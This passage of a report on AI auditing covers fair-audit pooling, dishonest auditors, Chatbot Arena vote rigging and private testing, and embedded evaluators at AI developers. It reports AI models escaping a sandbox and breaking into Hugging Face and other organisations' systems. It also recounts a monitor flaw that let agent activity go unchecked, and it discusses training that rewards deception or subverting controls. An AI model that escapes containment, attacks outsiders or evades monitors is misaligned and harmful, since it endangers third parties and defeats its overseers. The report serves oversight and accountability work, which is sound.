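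Each auditor reports four numbers: how many questions it asked about each group, and how many of each received a positive decision. The network adds up these counts and calculates the gap from the totals. Averaging the auditors' own gaps can give a very different answer, as in this example:

| | Comments about A | Flagged | Comments about B | Flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 0 | +0.10 |
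| Auditor 2 | 10 | 6 | 90 | 45 | +0.10 |
| Both together | 100 | 15 | 100 | 45 | −0.30 |

Each auditor alone would conclude that the model flags group A more often, but when they pool their results, they find that it flags group B three times as often. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure is the correct measure of demographic parity if the combined questions resemble the model's real traffic.

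Demographic parity doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. Auditor 2's comments may have contained more abuse, in which case even a perfect moderator would flag more of them. The same pooling works for measures that use the correct answers, but the auditors then need to know those answers.

### How two liars can hide a gap

Auditors never see each other's questions, so they can't check each other's counts. In the example, a dishonest auditor could falsely report that the model flagged none of another 100 comments on group B. The flag rate for group B would fall from 45 out of 100 to 45 out of 200, and the gap would shrink from −0.30 to −0.075. A second identical report would lower the rate to 45 out of 300, or 15 percent, and the gap would disappear.

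Biswas and colleagues simulated a larger audit with 20 honest auditors. The model flagged comments about Muslims more often than comments about Christians, with a true gap of −0.23. Each dishonest auditor claimed to have tested as many comments as the largest honest auditor, all about Muslims and none flagged. When every auditor reported once, two dishonest auditors were enough to move the result into the range counted as fair, and a third pushed it above zero.

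Such a report isn't obviously false, because an honest organization might hold comments about only one group. The usual defenses, taking the median of all reports or dropping the most extreme ones, therefore work badly. They remove honest auditors with unusual data as well as liars, and the audit needs the honest auditors' data to be representative.

### Comparing reports with the sender's past

AUDITOPUS collects results in rounds. Each auditor may add only a fixed number of questions per round (300 in the main experiments), so a dishonest auditor can't dominate the total with one huge report. The auditors then compare each new report with the same sender's earlier ones. An honest auditor draws its questions at random from a fixed set, so its rates should stay fairly steady. If a dishonest auditor keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the honest reports, its rates will fluctuate.

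The comparison covers the share of questions about group A and the rate of positive decisions for each group. For each of these, the receiving auditor calculates how many standard deviations the new report lies from what the sender's past would predict. The largest of the three results is the suspicion score, *S*, which is capped at 8. The report then counts with a weight of

1 / (1 + *S*)².

Suppose an auditor's past reports show that the model flags 20 percent of comments about group A, and the auditor's next report covers 150 such comments. The expected number of flags is 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. If the auditor reports 33 flags and its other rates are normal, *S* is about 0.6 and the report gets a weight of 0.39. If it reports 60 flags, *S* is about 6.1 and the weight is 0.02, and good behavior later does not restore the lost weight.

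Biswas and colleagues tested the method with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 liars. One model guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and another flagged toxic comments. All six cases were unfair, so a verdict of "fair" was always wrong.

| Decision | Groups compared | True gap | Wrong verdicts without a defense | Wrong verdicts with AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Men and women | −0.27 | 95% | 0% |
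| Physician | Women and men | −0.15 | 97% | 0% |
| Teacher | Men and women | −0.06 | 100% | 9% |
| Toxic | Christians and Muslims | −0.23 | 95% | 0% |
| Toxic | Christians and Jews | −0.19 | 99% | 0% |
| Toxic | Black and white people | −0.06 | 97% | 78% |

On both datasets, AUDITOPUS reduced the average error in the measured gap by 78 percent, from about 0.16 to 0.03. Even when 19 of 39 auditors (49 percent) were lying, it never declared any of the four clearly unfair cases fair.

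It was wrong in half of the audits in the last case, where the true gap lay only 0.01 outside the fair band. This happened even without liars, because honest reports also vary by chance and lose some of their weight. Auditors would do better to treat a result this close as undecided.

### Liars who stick to their story

Every liar in these experiments kept changing its numbers from round to round, which is the behavior AUDITOPUS looks for. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent liar can evade checks based on past behavior, but argue that it then can't respond to the honest reports.

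A liar may not need that ability. In the case of Christians and Muslims, the 20 honest auditors held about 2,900 comments each. If five liars steadily claimed the same number of comments about Muslims and reported that none were flagged, simple pooling would shrink the gap from −0.23 to about −0.03, which is inside the fair band. Fewer liars might be enough under AUDITOPUS, because perfectly steady reports lose less weight than honest ones. The developer could tell the liars how large a gap they needed to hide.

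The design admits only identified members and assumes that those who lie don't coordinate with each other, although each may be working with the developer. That assumption is hard to believe if the same company pays them all.

The experiments also included no fair models, so they don't show how easily a competitor's allies could make a fair model look biased. They were simulations that used stored answers from two small open-weight models, so the method has not yet been tested on a live closed model.

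Spot checks could help catch invented counts. Each auditor could publish a hash of its questions and answers, then show a random sample to an inspector, who would ask the model the same questions again. Closed models can answer differently the second time, but an auditor who had made up most of its answers would still stand out. A dishonest auditor could pass this check by choosing harmless comments about group B and reporting the model's real answers. To catch that, the inspector would also have to find out where the questions came from.

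### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard created in 2023 and now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then finds the scores that best fit the votes. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

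The site hides the models' names so that people can't just vote for their favorite. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that attackers can identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95 percent accuracy. In a simulated copy of the site, roughly a thousand votes were enough to promote a chosen model or demote a competitor.

Attackers can also raise a model's ranking by voting in contests between other models, because all the scores depend on each other. In simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), attackers who voted strategically in every contest raised their model's ranking more than those who voted only when it appeared.

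The researchers behind the thousand-vote attack worked with the site's developers on defenses. The site already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. The researchers concluded that the full set of defenses makes an attack substantially more expensive. In September 2025, the site also began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This could catch crude attacks, but it may also discard votes from honest people with unusual tastes. An attacker who votes sensibly in most contests and lies in only a few would be harder to find.

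### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers could also raise their scores without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Popular developers also received much more data. Google and OpenAI together got about 40 percent of the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 percent. Developers can train on the prompts that visitors send. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related automated benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They also found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially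 listed only 47 as retired.

To measure the benefit of private testing, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The paper also reports larger gains from simulations, but its figures conflict. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it gives about 50 points from testing 20.

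LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in. It said any developer could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024. It also noted that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped.

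Even with that overlap, publishing only the best score rewards luck, as it does with repeated runs of a test. If each score has a 95 percent margin of error of 21 points, the best of 27 identical copies will start about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct this, as the operators say, but the launch score may get the most attention. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since the operators run the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

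Visitors to Chatbot Arena had also voted on a different Llama 4 model from the one Meta released. The site acknowledged in April 2025 that Meta had customized that model to appeal to human voters. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The site then added the public version.

### What Arena has changed

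Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. Since September 2025, if people voted before a model's release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena also publishes a list of retired models. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

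Arena has not adopted what may be the most important proposal, to publish every private score permanently. Developers can still test several versions anonymously and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of, for example, three versions at a time, but Arena's policy refers only to the system's capacity. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these private tests.

Even a fair vote would measure which answers people like, and people may prefer a model that helps with something dangerous. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures failures in real sessions with AI agents, such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims that a task is complete. This is closer to a safety test, but visitors only supply the sessions, while Arena defines the failures and calculates the scores.

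## What access and accountability do named auditors and government institutes have?

Some named auditors now work inside AI companies, where they can question staff and inspect systems that a decentralized network could not reach. Developers grant nearly all of this access voluntarily and usually keep some control over what the auditors publish. In return for access, auditors accept duties, such as confidentiality, that nobody could enforce against an anonymous node operator.

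### What each kind of access can show

Black-box access shows how a model responds to the prompts that somebody tried. With deeper access, an evaluator can also investigate why the model responds that way and how the company manages it. In the 1,000-question test, applied to a closed model, each kind of access would add something:

| What the evaluator can use | What it could conclude | What it still could not tell |
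|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | The model complied with 80 of 1,000 dangerous requests | Whether the developer had trained it on the questions |
| A "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals | How much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer | Whether the model mentioned that it might be in a test | Reasoning that the model did not write down |
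| Training data, reward signals and earlier versions | Whether training taught the model to refuse these particular questions | How the company uses the finished model |
| Internal documents | What the company knew and what it planned to do | Whether staff follow the plan |
| Systems and staff, as an embedded evaluator | Whether safeguards work in practice | What happens outside the agreed scope |

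Most outside evaluators still test models remotely through the developer's interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Some get unreleased or helpful-only versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, misses too much. A company may use a model internally long before then, and the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

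Apollo, an evaluation organization that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants to do this deeper work itself, so it stands to benefit from its argument. But an incident in July 2026 supports that argument. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

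Apollo Research also proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. These could reveal that training rewarded deception even if the finished model behaved well in tests.

An embedded evaluator gets access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can be safer for the developer than giving deep access remotely, because remote evaluators need login credentials that attackers can steal. Onsite evaluators can use the company's computers in a supervised room, so the developer works with a known evaluator and doesn't have to send secret weights to a stranger. The evaluator may still overhear or remember trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor.

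### AVERI's four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and more on evidence they gather themselves. Below, "gray-box" access means partial access to a model's internals, and "white-box" access means full access.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
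|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, reasoning traces and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Gray-box access, training logs, safety documents and interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
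| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

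The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They said the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if large investments began soon.

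Auditors at the second level could find private practice runs, which proofs and public registers can't reveal. They rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations and look for results it left out. They also check whether customers get the audited model. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

At the highest levels, auditors would need some of the same technology as decentralized networks, including hardware attestation and cryptographic records of computing work, because an auditor who suspects fraud can't rely on logs that the company could have edited. So verifiable computation could help named auditors even if no decentralized network runs safety tests.

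Cheaper computing would barely reduce the price of an audit. Generating the answers for the 1,000-question test costs a few cents, while the most basic audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of an audit's work is deciding what to test, questioning people and interpreting the results.

### What government institutes can see

Governments have also had to negotiate with developers for access. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind has let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test its most capable models since November 2023. In December 2025, the two signed a memorandum of understanding under which Google DeepMind shares models, data and ideas for joint research, and they plan to publish together. Such a memorandum usually isn't legally binding, so either side could probably end the arrangement.

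AISI has had deeper access than ordinary customers. It ran cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off, and it was AISI itself that reported that agents had acted against outsiders during those tests. In October 2026, it published an independent investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These disclosures are good evidence that AISI can publish findings that embarrass a developer, but they don't show that it could publish everything it learns.

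The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also started with voluntary arrangements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release.

Singapore's institute tested Gemini in the double-blind pilot by agreement with Google.

A government, unlike a private auditor, can pass a law that makes access compulsory. Brundage and colleagues expect government involvement to be necessary at their highest level, partly for enforcement and partly because some relevant information concerns national security.

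### What evaluators found on the inside

The strongest evidence for deep access comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In March 2026, it conducted the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors became much less likely to check it.

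No number of prompts could have revealed this flaw, because it was in Anthropic's monitoring software and not in the model.

Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

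METR had much less access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

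METR still learned something from the internal report that outsiders could not have learned by querying the models. The report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not inspect the monitoring itself for this review, and the public has to rely on METR's account of what the examples show.

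Anthropic gave METR more information for a second review, which covered the use of AI to automate AI research. METR received a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

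Reviews can also change what a developer tells the public. METR (2026) published a review of the same section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, then an updated version, and said it expected Anthropic to make corresponding changes to the public report.

### The September 2026 commitments

The Hugging Face incident increased pressure on developers to give outside evaluators access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

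Evaluators quickly published their own demands. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
- Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to limited redactions, and speak directly to the company's board.
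- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should not depend on pleasing them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories lead organizations that could be hired for such work, so they would benefit from more of it. But most of the conditions either limit what evaluators may do or protect readers, and they give outsiders a useful standard for judging the programs that followed.

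OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed its conditions, and would try to break the model's safeguards. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

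Giving a company time to fix a problem before an auditor publishes it makes sense when immediate publication would help attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the auditor finds that the company misled the public, because the delay then protects only the company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, a developer might claim that its training did not reward a model for working against the company, and the evaluator would look for cases where it did. Readers could then see exactly what the evaluator tested. But a developer may avoid making the claims hardest to defend, so evaluators also need to be able to add their own.

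Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It calls its principles a minimal starting point.

### How the companies carried out their promises

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic and other companies had promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

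OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo employees will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

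Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

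Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary pilot but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

The critics are right that the program falls short of what was promised. The approved list is the most important problem, because an evaluator who can speak freely only to people the company chose may never hear from those with the most serious concerns. The pilot still gives outsiders training data and unreleased models that no black-box tester could obtain.

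OpenAI says Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and includes helping them debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Under the definition in *FLARE-AI*, it would probably count as second-party evaluation.

### Who controls the published report

Readers usually see only what an evaluator and a developer have agreed to publish. The terms vary considerably, even between two METR reviews of the same company:

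| Assessment | What the evaluator could use | The developer's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on it |
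| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

A veto can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator knows the developer could block a harsh report. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not alter their conclusions. Readers can't verify this without the earlier draft, but they can take the veto into account because METR disclosed it.

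Disclosing redactions is a useful compromise when some secrets are legitimate. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from any redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

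Apollo also agreed to publish information from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee said that OpenAI ran the 1,000-question test ten times and published only the best result, Apollo would have to find the other nine runs in the company's records or get OpenAI to confirm them before publishing the claim. The rule guards against rumors, but it makes Apollo's findings depend on which records it can search.

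Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every three months and state whether redactions affect their conclusions. They also recommend that evaluators raise serious unresolved concerns with the company's board or another oversight body, then with the government if that fails.

### Consent, selection and pay

All of these arrangements let the developer decide whom to admit. Charnock and colleagues note that voluntary assessments expose cooperative developers to bad publicity and lawsuits, while developers that refuse avoid those risks. They also mention exit clauses that would let developers withdraw before evaluators publish anything. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they would also let a company withhold the most important findings.

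The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. This overstates the problem, because researchers can test public models without permission, but it is mostly right about claims that depend on non-public information.

The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating developers and assign an auditor to each job. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. Decentralized networks that choose nodes at random offer a similar benefit, but the clearinghouse would also know who its auditors were and could exclude those with conflicts of interest.

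Developers could choose not to participate in a federal clearinghouse, and it could come under political pressure. The federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A developer would still find the clearinghouse harder to influence than an auditor it had chosen and paid.

The number of clients an auditor has affects its financial incentive to be honest. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who all pay the same fee. If it publishes an unwelcome finding about one of them, it loses that client. If it hides the finding and somebody exposes it, it loses all *n*. Hiding the finding therefore costs more on average only if the probability of exposure is greater than 1/*n*, which is 10 percent with ten clients and 50 percent with two. An auditor with only one client has no financial reason to be honest, because it would lose no more from exposure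 than from publishing.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their second level to have several sources of revenue. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. They also call for standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a favorable auditor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would prohibit payments that depend on an evaluation's findings, as well as other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Apollo Research says it has a narrower rule for its staff, which bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Neither rule stops evaluators from wanting the company to invite them back.

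### A few people and millions of transcripts

Auditors also have too few people to review all the material. METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

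The first scan in Anthropic's search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude. Six people spending one minute on each would need about 13 years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore have to use samples and AI tools, and they need enough independence to choose the samples themselves.

A company could truthfully announce that outsiders had access to its systems even if they had no time to examine them, a danger summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluation report should therefore state what the evaluators checked, how they chose it and what they could not see.

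More evaluators would help, but Charnock and colleagues say that few organizations are qualified and that embedding takes their staff away from other evaluations and research. Using several organizations doesn't necessarily provide a second opinion. OpenAI's four assessors each have their own focus, so if one misses a problem, the others may never look for it. At Brundage and colleagues' highest level, several teams would verify the company independently. Repeated runs in a decentralized network are useful for the same reason.

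### What a named auditor can lose

A named auditor risks lawsuits as well as the loss of its fee. A developer can sue it for breaking a secrecy agreement, and people who relied on a false report may also have a legal claim, depending on the country and the contract. A court can also order a person or company to hand over evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention a US case in which a judge ordered Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

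An anonymous operator can lose its deposit and the reputation attached to its key. But a deposit large enough to deter a big bribe may be more than honest operators can afford, as the earlier example showed, and the operator can return under a new key. A disgraced auditing firm can't easily hide its history, and its staff may struggle to find similar work.

Some of this accountability is only proposed. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees US financial auditors. The federation also wants formal accreditation. Until such a system exists, nobody can disqualify an AI auditor, and a careless one mainly risks losing contracts, being sued and damaging its reputation.

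Accountability can also discourage honest criticism. A developer could sue an auditor over an accurate report, or withdraw the auditor's access or funding. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices.

Anonymity could protect a critic from the same retaliation. It is most useful when others can check the evidence without trusting the critic. For example, if an anonymous person publishes prompts and settings that make an open-weight model give dangerous help, anyone can rerun them. An anonymous claim about what somebody saw inside a company is much harder to check.

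### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

One of those requirements is to publish a safety framework. Charnock and colleagues explain that the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, not whether its model is safe, so a developer with an unambitious framework might pass.

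The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires something closer to the evaluations discussed here. Developers that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", so they are responsible for finding the evaluators.

A permissionless network would probably not qualify under either text on its own. An Illinois developer has to retain an auditor, and can't readily sign a contract with a changing group of unknown operators. The audit also concerns the company's conduct, which the auditor can't establish by running a model. Under the European code, a cryptographic key doesn't show its owner's qualifications or whether the owner works for the developer.

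A company that operates a permissioned network would have a better chance, because it could sign the contract, check its members' qualifications and exclude those with conflicts of interest. A named evaluator could also use a network as a tool. To test an open-weight model, the evaluator could choose the questions, have strangers on the network run the test, check their proofs or recompute their answers, and take responsibility for the final report. A regulator would then know whom to question if the result turned out to be wrong.
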